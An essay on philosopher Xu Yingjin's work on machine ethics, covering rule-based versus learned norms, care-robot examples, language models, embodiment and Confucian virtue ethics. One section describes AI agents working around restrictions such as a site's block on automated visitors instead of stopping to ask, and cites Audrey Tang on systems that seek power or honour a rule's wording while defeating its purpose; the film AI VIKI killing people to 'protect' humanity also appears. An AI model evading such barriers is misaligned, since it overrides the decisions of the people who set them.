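# Xu Yingjin on AI Ethics and Machine Morality

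## Who Xu Yingjin is and what machine ethics asks

Xu Yingjin (born 1978) is a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai who writes on artificial intelligence, language and the theory of knowledge. Much of his work on AI bears on what a machine would have to be like before moral norms could guide its conduct. His answers focus on how the machine thinks, what body it has and whose data it uses.

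The question belongs to machine ethics, the study of how to make a machine act on moral norms. The ethics of using machines is a different subject, which covers, for example, whether the people who run a nursing home may film its residents. A problem in machine ethics is how to build a robot for that home that can decide whether it should report a resident who has stopped taking her pills.

### From Wittgenstein to machines

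Xu has spent nearly his whole career at Fudan University. Its faculty page, *Yingjin Xu*, lists a bachelor's degree in 1999, a doctorate in 2004 and a full professorship from 2013, as well as a student year in Rome and a postdoctoral stay at Notre Dame in the United States. His dissertation was on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the Austrian-born philosopher whose later work explains a word's meaning by how people use it. It won a national prize in 2006. Xu began working on AI that same year, starting from Wittgenstein's ideas, according to the statement that accompanies his 2024 prize essay, *How to Digitalize Confucianism on a Planetary Scale*.

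He also specializes in modern Japanese philosophy. Shanghai Forum's *Xu Yingjin* lists Nishida Kitaro and Watsuji Tetsuro among the thinkers he studies. This interest carries over into his work on machines. He has held a state grant to study how general AI relates to particular cultural milieus, and the grant's title uses a Chinese word for "milieu", *fengtu*, that also appears in the title of Watsuji's best-known book.

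Xu made his name with *Mind, Language, and Machine*, which People's Publishing House published in October 2013. Its subtitle describes a dialogue between Wittgenstein's thought and the philosophy of AI. Fudan, where he is a professor, calls it the most comprehensive study of the philosophy of AI in China, and the book won prizes in 2015 and 2022. Its guiding idea is that Wittgenstein and AI research have something to offer each other. This goes against a common reading of Wittgenstein, on which his philosophy shows that machines cannot think.

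The reading rests on Wittgenstein's remarks about following a rule. A pupil who has learned to "add two" writes 2, 4, 6 and so on, then writes 1,004 after 1,000, convinced that he is carrying on as before. The formula alone does not rule this out. One continuation is correct because of a shared practice in which people apply the rule, correct one another and give reasons. A computer has a mechanism that produces the right numbers, but on this view it does not follow a rule, because nothing counts as right or wrong for it. The fullest version of the argument is Stuart Shanker's 1998 monograph, which the opening chapter of *Wittgenstein and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) describes as the last concentrated treatment of the subject.

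In *Does Wittgenstein Actually Undermine the Foundation of Artificial Intelligence?*, Xu (2016) tries to refute Shanker. He addresses Shanker's use of Wittgenstein's remarks, the argument from rule-following, and the supposed alliance between AI and psychologism, the view that the laws of logic merely describe how minds happen to work. He wants to make room for a reading of Wittgenstein that is friendly to AI, which the dialogue in the book's subtitle depends on.

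Xu's earlier article, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Learn from Wittgenstein's On Certainty?* (2014), is more constructive. It starts from Wittgenstein's last notebooks, which compare our beliefs to a river. Some beliefs form the bed, others flow over it, and the bed itself can shift over time. Xu infers that a thinking machine should respond to context and avoid storing masses of truisms, such as that a cup goes on existing when one leaves the room, because they would swell its store of knowledge and slow its computations. He judges several ways of building AI by this standard, including Bayesian systems, which update probabilities as evidence comes in, and connectionist ones, which use networks of simple units. The article is about knowledge in general, but the difficulty is just as serious for morality. Following the rule "Do not harm the patient" depends on many facts about bodies,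 stairs, kettles and moods that nobody would think to write down.

For some years he continued to approach the subject mainly through language. In 2012 he proposed a way for computers to process Chinese, modeled on the Han-dynasty scholar Xu Shen's theory of how characters are formed. In 2018 he proposed a "Japanese Room", a reworking of John Searle's famous "Chinese Room" argument that a program could handle Chinese symbols without understanding them. Some Japanese expressions depend on the speaker's bodily situation, according to the abstract on the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature*'s author page for Xu. Ethics became prominent in his work in 2017, when he and Liu Xiaoli published a paper on Kant's ethics and cognitive science. The 2024 essay, which won the Berggruen Prize Essay Competition, combined Confucian ideas with "small dataism", his name for AI that uses little data and processes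 it where it arises.

### What the field is after

Liao (2025), in *The Philosophical Foundations, Basic Characteristics and Methods of Machine Ethics*, describes the field's practical task as designing and implementing ethical decision-making in computers, robots and other automated machines. Liao, who directs the Institute of Logic and Cognition at Zhejiang University, thinks engineers can no longer avoid this task. Shortages of nursing staff will bring care robots into people's homes, where a robot may have to weigh a patient's privacy against her health, or decide whether to recharge its battery before handing out medicine. Developers cannot list in advance every combination of causes the robot will meet.

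Liao does not regard such a robot as a full moral agent and calls its decisions those of a "weak agent". We may speak of its beliefs and aims where that helps us predict what it will do, but it feels nothing and cannot bear blame. Its choices reflect the moral concerns of the people they affect, who often disagree. With a driverless car, for example, regulators worry about legality and manufacturers about liability, while passengers and pedestrians each worry about their own safety.

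The same problem arises in AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend. Xu (2025), in *“人机对齐问题”对 DeepSeek 提出的哲学挑战* ("The Philosophical Challenge That the Alignment Problem Poses to DeepSeek"), objects that there is no single "human user". When people with conflicting values share a system, it has no one set of intentions to match.

Machine ethics can build on three main families of moral theory, which Liao sorts by whether they put the act, its results or the person acting first. In duty-based ethics, or deontology, an act is right if it accords with a moral rule or obligation, whoever performs it. In Immanuel Kant's version, people may act only on a principle they could want everybody to act on. In consequence-based ethics, of which utilitarianism is the best-known form, the right act is the one that produces the most well-being. In virtue ethics, an act is good when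 it expresses good character, such as honesty or courage.

Aristotle, the main ancient source of virtue ethics, held that good character aims at a mean between extremes and needs practical wisdom to find it. Xu describes the goal of alignment in these terms, and he stresses that the mean varies with the situation and is not a fixed midpoint.

All of these theories are hard for an engineer to implement. Rules conflict, have exceptions, and are vague in borderline cases. Well-being has to be measured, and different measures give different answers. Virtues also conflict, and nobody has defined kindness precisely enough to program it.

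### Three ways to get norms into a machine

Choosing a moral theory doesn't settle how to build it into a machine. Suppose a care robot looks after Mrs Lin, who is eighty and lives alone. One evening she refuses her blood-pressure tablet and asks the robot not to tell her daughter.

In a top-down design, people write the robot's norms before it enters the house. They may write a list of rules: keep the resident's confidences, report dangers to her health, never give medicine by force. Or they may write a single principle, such as "maximize well-being", and leave the robot to work out what follows. Either way, an inspector can read the norm and check the robot's conduct against it. But in Mrs Lin's case the rule about confidences conflicts with the rule about dangers, so the designers must rank them. If health comes first, the robot will report every missed vitamin pill unless another rule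 defines "danger". That rule will have to specify which tablet she missed, how many she has missed and whether she seems dizzy, and each of these terms will need explaining in turn. The rule-list approach, which tries to make a machine moral by giving it a fixed set of written rules, is the simplest top-down design and faces this difficulty directly.

In a bottom-up design, the robot learns its norms from cases. Its makers might collect ten thousand cases in which a patient refused medicine, record what the nurse did and whether colleagues approved, and adjust a program until its decisions match the approved ones. The robot might then say nothing about one missed tablet but ring the daughter after the third, even though nobody specified that threshold. It can learn distinctions that good nurses make but can't put into words, but it will also learn the nurses' prejudices, and an inspector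 won't be able to trace them to a particular line of code.

So it matters where the cases come from. In March 2025 Xu tested this on DeepSeek, a Chinese large language model. He posed as an unmarried woman with a comfortable income, her own home and no hurry to marry, and asked whether she should marry soon, as her parents wished. DeepSeek advised her to put her own view first and keep her options open. Xu observes that the answer left out any duty to raise children or carry on the community, and he concludes that Chinese online writing about marriage, from which the model learned, leans towards liberalism. A single exchange is weak evidence for that conclusion, especially as the character he played somewhat favoured the answer he got and he reports no trial with a different one. But his underlying worry, that a machine learning from cases takes on the outlook of whoever supplied them, does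 not depend on the test.

In the mixed design Liao describes, the machine applies its rules first and, where they conflict, chooses the option with the greatest utility. Mrs Lin's robot, whose two rules conflict, would compare the harm of a missed dose with the harm of a broken confidence. Liao's rules and utility principle are both written norms, but the robot could estimate harm from past cases, which would combine top-down limits with bottom-up judgement. It would never force the tablet on her, regardless of those cases, but it would use them to decide whether tonight's refusal warrants a phone call. This may be a sensible compromise, but somebody still has to decide what the fixed limits are, and the robot still has to recognise when it has reached one, such as whether hiding the tablet in her porridge counts as force.

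### Architectures and language models

To answer that question, a robot would need not only a store of norms but some grasp of what Mrs Lin wants and what she would say if she found out. For this Xu turns to cognitive architecture, the basic design by which a thinking system stores knowledge, draws inferences, forms goals and learns. One of his examples is a scheme that the computer scientist Yann LeCun developed at Meta. It has separate modules for perceiving, predicting what the world will do, estimating how bad an action's results will be, planning, short-term memory and coordinating the other modules. A designer with such a scheme can at least ask which module a norm should go into. For reasoning in language, Xu favours NARS, the Non-Axiomatic Reasoning System, Pei Wang's design for a general intelligence that reasons with too little knowledge and time. It gives each belief a degree of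 confidence, which counter-examples can lower.

Xu and Chen (2022), in *How to Make Artificial Intelligence Capable of Speaking Human Language?*, explain why they would start there. Nobody could finish a catalogue of fitting responses to everything people might say, but one general architecture could produce them even in situations nobody had catalogued. They compare the plan to Newton's mechanics, which began as pure theory and then found endless uses. The comparison is generous to their plan, since Newton's theory worked and Xu and Chen have no talking machine of this kind to show.

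A large language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to predict and produce language. It differs fundamentally from a rule system, in which programmers write facts and rules in symbols. Xu and Chen mention one such system, SHRDLU, an early program by Terry Winograd that could converse about a small world of toy blocks. If a rule system refuses a request, its author can trace the rules that led to the refusal. A language model starts without such rules. Pre-training adjusts a vast set of numerical weights until the model predicts well what comes next in a text. Xu gives the example that Chinese texts often contain "drink tea", now and then "eat tea" and almost never "drink rice", so the model learns to predict "tea" after "drink". Further training then encourages some answers and discourages others, and people supply many of the judgements for this. Xu cites the Kenyan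 workers whom OpenAI engaged through the firm Sama to screen ChatGPT's material for discriminatory content.

The norms this process produces are spread across the model's weights. Developers can test for them and shift them but cannot read them directly. Most of a model's moral behaviour is therefore bottom-up, but developers also train models on guidelines they write, so the leading systems are mixed designs.

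Xu believes that language models cannot achieve alignment at all, because he sees their training as a digital version of how psychologists conditioned rats and pigeons with food. Some of his evidence was already out of date in 2025. He gives ChatGPT's limit as about 4,000 characters at a time and infers that it could not keep track of the plot of a long novel, but by then leading models could take in a whole novel at once. His objection to the training method does not depend on that figure.

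### Xu's main texts by date

- 2013: *Mind, Language, and Machine*, in Chinese.
- 2014: Xu's article on Wittgenstein's *On Certainty*, in English.
- 2016: Xu's reply to Shanker, in English.
- 2017: *Kantian Ethics from the Perspective of Cognitive Science*, with Liu Xiaoli.
- 2018: the "Japanese Room" article, in Chinese with an English abstract.
- 2022: Xu and Chen on language processing, in Chinese with an English abstract.
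- 2024: the Berggruen prize essay, which Fudan University lists under another English title, *Planetary Digital Life from a Confucian Perspective*.
- 2025: Xu on alignment and DeepSeek, in Chinese.
- 2025: an article on language models and the Japanese philosopher Miki Kiyoshi, in Chinese with an English abstract.

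## Why written rules are not enough: meaning, body and mind

The best-known list of rules for machines comes from fiction. *The hermeneutical intractability of Asimov's three laws of robotics* (Coyne, 2015) reproduces the three laws that every robot in Isaac Asimov's stories carries in its "positronic brain". A robot may not injure a human being or stand by while one comes to harm. It must obey human orders unless they conflict with the first law, and it must protect itself unless that conflicts with either of the others. This is a good list of rules because Asimov ranked them and covered omissions as well as acts, but he left the robot to work out what "harm" means.

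In *阐释的偏差* ("The Deviation of Hermeneutics"), Xu (2022) discusses a case of this kind, VIKI, the central computer in the film *I, Robot*. VIKI decides that humanity will do better if some people die, and presents the killing as a plan to protect humanity. It treats each person as a consumer, divides the world's resources by the number of consumers and finds too little to go round. Xu objects that people also produce things, that ageing may shrink the population, and that people belong to families, localities and nations whose claims nobody can add up into a single total. He is criticising the film-makers' assumption that a machine with great calculating power also has an overview of everything. But the case also shows how a machine could have a rule about protecting people, calculate without error and still get protection badly wrong.

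In the same article, Xu also objects that whoever writes the rules must choose a moral theory, and people do not agree on which is right. In the "trolley problem", a runaway tram will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Anyone who programs an answer has already sided with utilitarianism, duty-based ethics or virtue ethics. Even if people agreed on a theory, the machine would still have to know what the words in the rules meant.

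### "Do not harm people"

The following illustrative cases are not Xu's. Suppose Mrs Lin's care robot has a single rule, "do not harm people", and a nurse arrives to give her a flu injection. The needle will hurt, break the skin and leave her arm sore, so a robot that took "harm" to mean pain or injury would stop the nurse.

That evening Mrs Lin asks whether her brother, whom the family has stopped mentioning, is dead. He is, and the truth will hurt her far more than the needle did. Yet many people would say that comforting her with a lie would wrong her more than telling her the truth.

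The next day is hot, and she pushes away a glass of water. Perhaps she isn't thirsty. Perhaps she has a fever and is confused, in which case leaving her alone is dangerous. Or perhaps she fell on her way to the toilet one night last week and has decided to drink less, in which case she needs a lamp in the corridor. The gesture looks the same each time, and without the reason for her refusal, the robot can't determine whether leaving her alone is respect or neglect.

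So pain and harm can each occur without the other. Adding a clause for each case would only introduce more words that need explaining, as happened with "danger" in the rule about her tablets.

### From the rule to the mind behind it

Xu's case for putting cognitive architecture at the centre of machine ethics can be pieced together from several of his papers. A rule guides a system only if the system understands the rule's words. Understanding a moral word means being able to apply it, for good reasons, in situations nobody has listed. A language program alone can't supply that ability, because the ability depends on knowledge of the world, guesses about what other people think and want, and the system's own aims. So anyone who wants a machine to follow a moral rule has to design the mind that will use the words, and perhaps part of the body.

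A machine can follow some rules without understanding them. A speed governor keeps a lorry below ninety kilometres an hour because a sensor can measure speed. Engineers protect factory workers from robot arms in much the same way, by capping force and speed. A written rule is enough when a measurement can replace the word. No measurement can replace "harm", "honest" or "cruel", so Xu's argument that rules need understanding is much stronger for a robot in Mrs Lin's flat than for one behind a factory fence.

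Xu and Chen claim that language alone cannot supply the understanding. They complain that language engineers look for a mapping from a program's input to its output and ignore the mind that human speech comes from. The American philosophers John Searle and Jerry Fodor did consider the mind behind speech. Searle held that expressing a wish or stating a belief depends on wishing and believing, and Fodor proposed an inner "language of thought" that operates before any public language. Xu and Chen have reservations about both theories but think they are right to start from the mind. Moral speech gives the idea some appeal, since something is wrong with an apology made without regret or any intention of changing, even if the wording is perfect.

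Xu and Chen also criticise programmers who assume they already know enough about the part of the world their system deals with, which they call a "God's-eye" view. They prefer a "mortal's" view, in which the programmer knows how the system's symbols support one another but not whether those links match causes in the world. A designer who assumes sufficient knowledge has no reason to let the system revise that knowledge, so the system becomes rigid, and writing a fixed moral code carries the same risk.

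In his article on DeepSeek, Xu applies the point to values. Everyone starts from "fore-judgments", assumptions that come with a culture and are often harmless. An aligned system should keep the harmless ones and remove harmful biases, but Xu does not think content alone is enough to tell the two apart. He defines a bias as a fore-judgment that an agent clings to despite striking counter-examples. A robot might assume that old people like company. The assumption becomes a bias if the robot keeps inviting the neighbours after Mrs Lin has repeatedly asked to be left alone. A filter for forbidden sentences would miss this. To correct it, the system needs parts that work together to hold the belief, recognise the counter-example and revise the belief.

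This is Xu's clearest argument for architecture, and it works well for factual generalisations but less well for norms. An old person who is happy alone counts against "old people like company", but it is hard to think of a counter-example to "children should look after their parents". An adult who neglects his parents breaks the norm without refuting it. If norms have no counter-examples, we cannot use Xu's definition to tell whether someone who holds on to a norm is being stubborn or principled.

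### What Kant's moral law asks of a mind

Kant's ethics rests on one law for everybody, so it may seem the easiest to write down. The title of Xu and Liu Xiaoli's 2017 paper, *Kantian Ethics from the Perspective of Cognitive Science*, which Fudan University lists among Xu's representative works, links Kantian ethics to the study of how minds work. Kant's example of a false promise shows why the two belong together.

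A man needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, knowing that he never will. Kant asks him to state the principle he would be acting on: "when I need money, I will borrow it on a promise I do not mean to keep." He must then imagine that everybody acts on it. Nobody would believe such promises, so nobody could borrow by making them. Kant concludes that the man may not act on the principle.

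Giving a machine the law as a sentence would not give it the abilities it needs to carry out this procedure. It would need access to its own aims to state what it was doing and why. It would have to describe the act at the right level of generality, since "borrow on a false promise from a man in a green hat" might pass the test only because it is so specific. It would also need to know how trust and lending work, and to reason about a hypothetical world. Finally, a failed test would have to stop it from acting.

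Xu later argued that the design of language models does not explain one of these abilities, reasoning about what is not the case. *Reflections on the Empiricist Assumption of Large Language Models* (2025) compares the models with David Hume's theory of mind, in which people build ideas out of simple impressions. The models start from tokens, small pieces of text, and represent each as a list of numbers derived from statistics about the text around it. Xu borrows his criticism from the Japanese philosopher Miki Kiyoshi, who objected that this idea of experience leaves out how experience stretches over time, refers to outside objects and involves an agent dealing with its surroundings. In the English abstract in the Journal of Dialectics of Nature, Xu says that model-builders have bypassed nearly all the middle and higher levels of architecture that thinking requires. He concludes that the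 models' design cannot explain how people make creative decisions and reason about unreal situations after learning from far less data. He traces models' "hallucinations", their confident false statements, to the same gap.

The comparison shows that designers did not build these abilities in, but trained models may still have them, because training can produce an ability that nobody designed. Xu's argument about data is stronger. A child learns what a promise is from a tiny fraction of the text that a language model needs, and a theory of mind ought to explain that difference.

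### Four complaints about machine language

In their paper on language processing, Xu and Chen made four complaints about the technology of the time. They were writing about language in general, so the applications to morality below are illustrations. They submitted the paper in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT appeared, and some of the complaints do not hold up well today.

Xu and Chen first complained that translation, speech recognition and chat programs were separate tools, owned by different companies and working on different principles. They saw little prospect of anyone combining them. They argued that a person who translates a text but can't explain it in her own language has not understood it, and that the same is true of a program. A care robot built from separate tools could also miss something morally important. If Mrs Lin says "it doesn't matter" in a flat voice,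 a speech recogniser that passes on only the words loses her tone, which is the evidence that it does matter. Single models now translate, summarise, explain and hold spoken conversations, so this complaint no longer describes the leading systems.

They also found language programs cut off from the rest of AI, especially from common-sense reasoning. People use language to do things, such as weighing a decision or persuading somebody, and this takes inference and a sense of what others are thinking. Moral words need both, since calling a remark cruel means judging what the speaker meant and how the listener would take it. Here too the technology has improved. In *Symbolism and Connectionism*, Xu Chao and Zhou Beihai compare hand-written logic with neural networks on common-sense reasoning, which the logical approach had long dominated. They find that language models now do better at it and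 can handle complex reasoning.

Xu and Chen's complaint that AI programs depend on people has held up better. They say that programs trained on big data "exploit" human intelligence and shine as the moon does, by reflected light. They add that such programs can hardly work without the internet. That is no longer true, since people now run language models offline on laptops, but the models still learned from what people wrote. For moral words, this dependence matters most where the writers were wrong or had never met the case in question, because a program that only reflects what people wrote cannot correct it. But children also learn moral words from other people, and some grow up to criticise their teachers, so depending on others at the start does not rule out independent judgement later.

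Wu, in *Will Philosophers Be Replaced*, defends training AI models on masses of data. Wu draws on Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, who held that we experience each thing against a "horizon" of further things we could go on to notice or expect. Wu reads this theory as supporting the big-data approach and attributes the models' faults to a different cause. In Wu's view, they need a model of the world that can grow and change, and a structure for time. Wu's view partly matches Xu's criticism that the models' version of experience leaves out time, but Wu does not conclude that big data was a mistake.

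Finally, Xu and Chen said that programs coped badly with metaphor, irony and puns, because their meaning depends on the situation and not on averages over many texts. People often use such language when they talk about moral matters. "I could kill my brother" is usually a complaint, and a robot that called the police would do serious harm. "Don't mind me" can be a reproach. Current models routinely handle such examples. Xu and Chen made the same criticism about dialects and minority languages with little text online, and that problem is harder to dismiss. If Mrs Lin speaks a village dialect, her robot may understand her least when she is frightened and finds it hardest to switch to Mandarin.

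### How much body does a moral word need?

Xu and Chen hold that having a body matters to language, but less than some philosophers think. They quote the remark in the ancient Daoist text *Zhuangzi* that one cannot talk about ice with a summer insect. The insect has never lived through a winter, so its senses limit what it can understand.

Xu and Chen propose a compromise modelled on Kant. They place forms of space and time that different senses can share between abstract concepts and raw sensation. A blind student and a sighted one perceive a classroom through different senses but grasp much the same layout. Linguists call these simple patterns image schemas. The concept "enter" combines three of them: an object, a path from a starting point to a goal, and a container. A bat that navigates by echoes, a pigeon that follows the Earth's magnetic field and a robot could all share this concept.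 Engineers would have to list such concepts, analyse them into schemas and then turn the schemas into algorithms. Xu and Chen admit that nobody has a mature method for the last step.

Some moral phrases fit this account. A robot could connect "invading someone's privacy" and "overstepping a boundary" with containers and paths. Thirst, pain and humiliation are harder, because a spatial pattern leaves out what is bad about them. Xu sees this difficulty in his article on film. Programs can learn to match faces with labels such as "happy", but a robot that does this has never been happy and does not know why people are. To build a machine with emotions, engineers would need a theory of how emotions arise that was abstract enough to apply beyond humans, and they would have to work out which parts of human emotion make sense only for us.

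Other philosophers argue more strongly that the body matters. Tian (2025) describes a critique, based on embodiment, that any AI agent understood purely as computation falls into traps, including those of the "disembodied mind" and the "moral machine". Guo's *The Body-Related Controversy in Embodied Cognition* reviews a long dispute about the body's role. Hubert Dreyfus argued that human thought is essentially bodily and tied to situations. The sociologist Harry Collins replied that taking part in social practices is what matters, rather than having a biological body.

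Ordinary experience supports Collins's view. People born unable to feel pain still learn what "hurt" means and that they should not hurt others. This shows that a person can learn a moral word without the sensation it refers to, though it doesn't prove that a machine with no body could do the same, since these people still have bodies. Xu also starts from Wittgenstein, who held that shared practice settles what counts as following a rule, and this seems closer to Collins's view than to Dreyfus's.

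### What models learn from text

Yuan Yulin (2025), a linguist at the University of Macau and Peking University, replies directly to the argument from embodiment in *ChatGPT 等语言大模型到底做对了什么？* ("What Exactly Did ChatGPT and Other Large Language Models Get Right?"). He rejects the comparison of language models to Searle's Chinese Room and prefers Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. A model is given only text, but he argues that it can reconstruct an approximate picture of the world that the text describes.

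Yuan tests the idea on the words "table" and "hungry". People write about putting things on tables and sitting at them, and about skipping breakfast, thinking of nothing but food and feeling better after a meal. Yuan argues that a model can learn how people deal with objects and sensations by analysing sentences that contain the two words, without touching a table or missing a meal. The same could hold for Mrs Lin's glass of water, since people have written a great deal about why the old and the sick refuse to drink.

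The written guidelines that developers also use in training differ from Asimov's list. Anthropic, for example, trains its Claude models on a long document it calls a constitution. It contains a few absolute prohibitions, but most of it explains the reasons behind Anthropic's principles so that the model can apply them to cases the document does not mention. This addresses the rule-list problem, because a reader who knows the purpose of "do not harm" can see why it does not forbid an injection. A leading model of 2026 can sort out Mrs Lin's three cases in conversation. It can explain why the nurse may go ahead, suggest a gentle way to tell Mrs Lin about her brother, and advise asking why she doesn't want the water.

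Xu cannot easily dismiss a model's sensible remarks about thirst as mere talk, because he and Chen measure intelligence by conversation. They argue that being able to speak a language is both necessary and sufficient for intelligence. If aliens landed and talked with us fluently for two hours, they say, we would have no reason to doubt their intelligence. Similarly, a philosophy professor finds out whether a student has understood Kant by setting an exam, not by watching how the student moves. Xu and Chen also say that conversation reveals how widely and deeply a speaker's senses reach, which is how they interpret the remark about the summer insect. By that standard, a model's sensible remarks about thirst are some evidence that it understands the word.

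They do have a partial defence, which is that conversation may be the best test of a mind without being the way to build one. A critic's review, they say, may be the best guide to a restaurant's cooking, but nobody learns to cook by studying how to write reviews. This defence was reasonable in 2022, when no program could converse competently on open topics. Training on text has since produced programs that can, so Xu has to show either that these programs fail his test in some way people have overlooked or that the test was wrong.

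### Knowing a rule and keeping it

A model can explain a rule well and still break it. Models that carry out tasks on a computer sometimes work around restrictions. Suppose someone asks a model to reorder Mrs Lin's tablets, and the pharmacy's website blocks automated visitors. The model may look for another way in when it should stop and ask.

This does not prove that the models misunderstand the words, since a system that finds a way round a barrier has usually registered it. More likely, finishing the task carries more weight than the restriction. The model may also treat the restriction as a technical fault, like a broken link, rather than as somebody's decision that it should go no further. That would be a failure to understand the restriction's purpose rather than its wording. Developers could separate the two explanations by asking the model, in a fresh conversation, what such a restriction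 is for. If it answers correctly but still evades the restriction during a task, the problem lies in its priorities.

Audrey Tang, Taiwan's former digital minister, argues that rules can fail even when a system understands them. Tang says people add rules to AI systems because a system that only maximises a score may seek power to raise it. But a fast enough system can outthink the people who wrote the rules and find ways to follow the wording while defeating the purpose. On this account, better understanding may make the problem worse, because a system that understands a rule exactly also knows what the rule leaves out.

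This kind of evasion gives little support to the argument from embodiment, because people have bodies and still evade restrictions all the time. It better supports Xu's emphasis on architecture, which covers how a system forms goals as well as how it understands words. In Kant's example, the man has to see that the false promise is wrong and then not make it. For current models, the second step looks harder than the first, and adding another sentence to the rules will not ensure that they take it.

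## What he takes from Confucian thought

The *Analects*, the record that Confucius's followers kept of his conversations, consists mostly of remarks about particular people and how they behaved, and contains few rules an engineer could copy into a program. Xu takes from Confucian thought an account of how people become good, which he wants to turn into a design for machines, and a view of how much a government should know about its people.

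### Learning virtue by analogy

Xu's *Confucian Virtue Ethics, Neural Computation and Cognitive Metaphors* (2017) treats Confucianism as a form of virtue ethics. He wants to restate it in the language of cognitive science so that a computer could model how people cultivate virtue.

He draws on two contemporary philosophers to clarify the Confucian theory. Linda Zagzebski explains good acts in terms of good people, so an act is kind because a kind person would do it. Christine Swanton thinks each virtue has a target, and an act is virtuous if it hits that target. If generosity aims at meeting someone's need, a lavish present that embarrasses the recipient misses that target, even if the giver meant well.

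Xu then looks for a program that could acquire such virtues. The philosopher Paul Churchland had proposed training a neural network, and he compared moral learning to learning to recognise faces. After enough examples, the network sorts new situations by their likeness to typical cases of cruelty or generosity. Xu objects that the levels of description "collapse" in such a model. He probably means that we can describe one movement as a bow, a greeting to a teacher and an act of respect, but a network has only numerical weights, with no separate place for each description. Nobody could then tell whether it had learned respect or only how to bow.

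He prefers metaphor, and his program would draw on a "corpus on Confucian moral exemplars" and apply what an admired person did to a new case. For example, in a traditional Chinese story, nine-year-old Huang Xiang fanned his father's pillow on summer nights and warmed the bedding with his body in winter. Mrs Lin's robot could match the father with Mrs Lin and the bedding with her bedroom, then turn on the heating before she goes to bed. Xu would run the program on NARS, which could drop this conclusion if she turned out to like a cold room.

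The main difficulty is knowing which features of the story to carry over. The robot might equally conclude that it should get into her bed. People see at once that the story is about comfort, and the program would need some way to recognise this too. Large language models, which are neural networks, now handle such analogies well. In *情境适应性人工智能道德决策何以可能* ("How Is Context-Adaptive Moral Decision-Making by AI Possible?"), Wang Liang argues that imitating exemplars suits machine learning because both start from particular cases. A preference for exemplars is therefore no reason for Xu to choose NARS over a neural network.

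Another difficulty is that Confucianism trains the emotions, and Xu's corpus gives a program none to train. *Of What Use Are the Odes?* (Slingerland 2011), an article on early Confucian ethics and cognitive science, begins with patients of the neuroscientist Antonio Damasio who had injuries to a part of the brain that processes emotion. Their memory, abstract reasoning and mathematical skill were intact, but Damasio found that such patients could still run their lives disastrously. This favours moral theories that, like Confucianism, train the emotions.

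Fu Changzhen (2026) roots Confucian ethics in the body and treats "seeing" as its decisive moment. Mencius, Confucius's most famous successor, told a story that shows why. King Xuan of Qi saw a frightened ox on its way to sacrifice and spared it, ordering his men to use a sheep he had not seen. Mencius urged him to extend to his people the pity he had felt for the ox. A program could draw the same analogy between the ox and the people, but without the pity that the king started from.

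### Good people before good criteria

In his 2024 essay, Xu builds a broader argument on Zagzebski's claim that we identify good people before we have criteria for goodness. A child, for example, can admire her grandmother's patience years before she can define patience. Xu infers that no Kantian criterion can capture the finer moral information in how exemplars behave. Followers have to absorb it by living in the local communities where exemplars emerge. He concludes that knowing what to do requires at least minimal loyalty to one's community and to the cultural hero at its centre.

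The first inference needs more support. People identified gold for thousands of years before chemists could define it by its atomic number, and having samples helped the chemists find that definition. Zagzebski models her theory on how words like "gold" and "water" work. Goodness may have no hidden structure to discover, but Xu would need to argue for that separately.

His argument does show that lists of rules are incomplete. A trainee who watched a good nurse with Mrs Lin could learn how long to wait before mentioning the tablet again and when to change the subject, and nobody could write all of that down. But the nurse also never forces a tablet on anyone, and the trainee could have learned that from a written rule.

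Rules can also correct exemplars. A village might admire a patriarch who feeds the poor and beats his wife. Someone who learned goodness only by copying him would have no reason to leave out the beatings. Xu's later definition of bias offers a partial answer. By that definition, the beatings are a striking counter-example to the villagers' assumption that the patriarch is a good man, and anyone who goes on revering him is biased. The definition works better here than it did for norms, because a person can disappoint his admirers. But the villagers must already believe that beating one's wife counts against a man, which they can't have learned from the patriarch.

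Xu relies mainly on literature to support his claim that exemplars must be local. He argues that if later Czech writers had not honoured Jaroslav Hašek, the author of *The Good Soldier Švejk*, many of them would probably have written in German, and the world might never have had Milan Kundera's novels. This shows how loyalty to a local figure can keep a literature alive, but not that moral exemplars work only locally. Xu's own essay mentions Shibusawa Eiichi, the "father of Japanese capitalism", who lived in another country more than two thousand years after Confucius and still revered him.

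### Seven rules for a Confucian robot

Liu (2023), in *Confucian Robotic Ethics*, tries to write Confucian virtues down as a moral code. JeeLoo Liu, a philosopher at California State University, Fullerton, accepts that Confucian ethics is not a system of rules, and says that only a liberal interpretation of the *Analects* will produce any. She arrives at seven:

- **Loyalty:** the robot must first of all fulfil its assigned role.
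- **Reciprocity:** it must not impose on people what they would least want when it has other options.
- **Trustworthiness:** it must speak and act in a trustworthy way, which occasionally allows a lie.
- **Righteousness:** it must assess each situation flexibly and make the most appropriate decision.
- **Humility:** it must be humble in manner and speech.
- **Respect:** it must respect its task and the person it is talking to.
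- **Humanity:** it must help people who are trying to become morally better, unless that breaks the rules of loyalty or reciprocity, and must refuse to help with anything immoral.

Confucius explained reciprocity as not doing to others what you would not want yourself. A robot has no wants of its own, so Liu gives it a ranking of human preferences to use instead. She also gives it a databank of how virtuous people have behaved and a way to learn from it, so her design partly resembles Xu's corpus.

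How her robots respond to the trolley problem depends on their roles. A robot driving the tram diverts it to save the five, because limiting the harm is part of its job, but a robot that happens to be passing does nothing. No robot, whatever its role, would push a man off a footbridge to stop the tram.

Liu leaves out filial piety, the devotion of children to their parents, although it is central to Confucian ethics. She thinks this duty belongs to human families, and that a robot with an exclusive bond to its designer or adopted parent could be a great danger to society. Xu, by contrast, wants household robots to put their own family's interests first.

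An earlier version of Liu's proposal appeared in Chinese in 2018 and drew two critical replies. *中国国内のAI倫理研究の現状について* ("The Current State of AI Ethics Research in China"; Hou 2022) summarises both. Wu Tongli objected that Liu had oversimplified the virtues. In Confucian thought, loyalty, reciprocity and humanity concern how a person and a community respond to each other in particular circumstances. Wu argued that Liu reduces loyalty to keeping to one's role, reciprocity to a list of forbidden acts, and humanity to asking permission before doing good and refusing to help with evil.

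Fang Xudong argued that putting roles first could make a robot morally indifferent. Mencius thought that anyone who saw a small child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. Suppose Mrs Lin's robot is bringing her tablets upstairs when it sees a neighbour's toddler climbing over the banister. Looking after toddlers is not its role, and nobody has asked it for help. The reciprocity rule restricts what the robot does to people and does not require a rescue.

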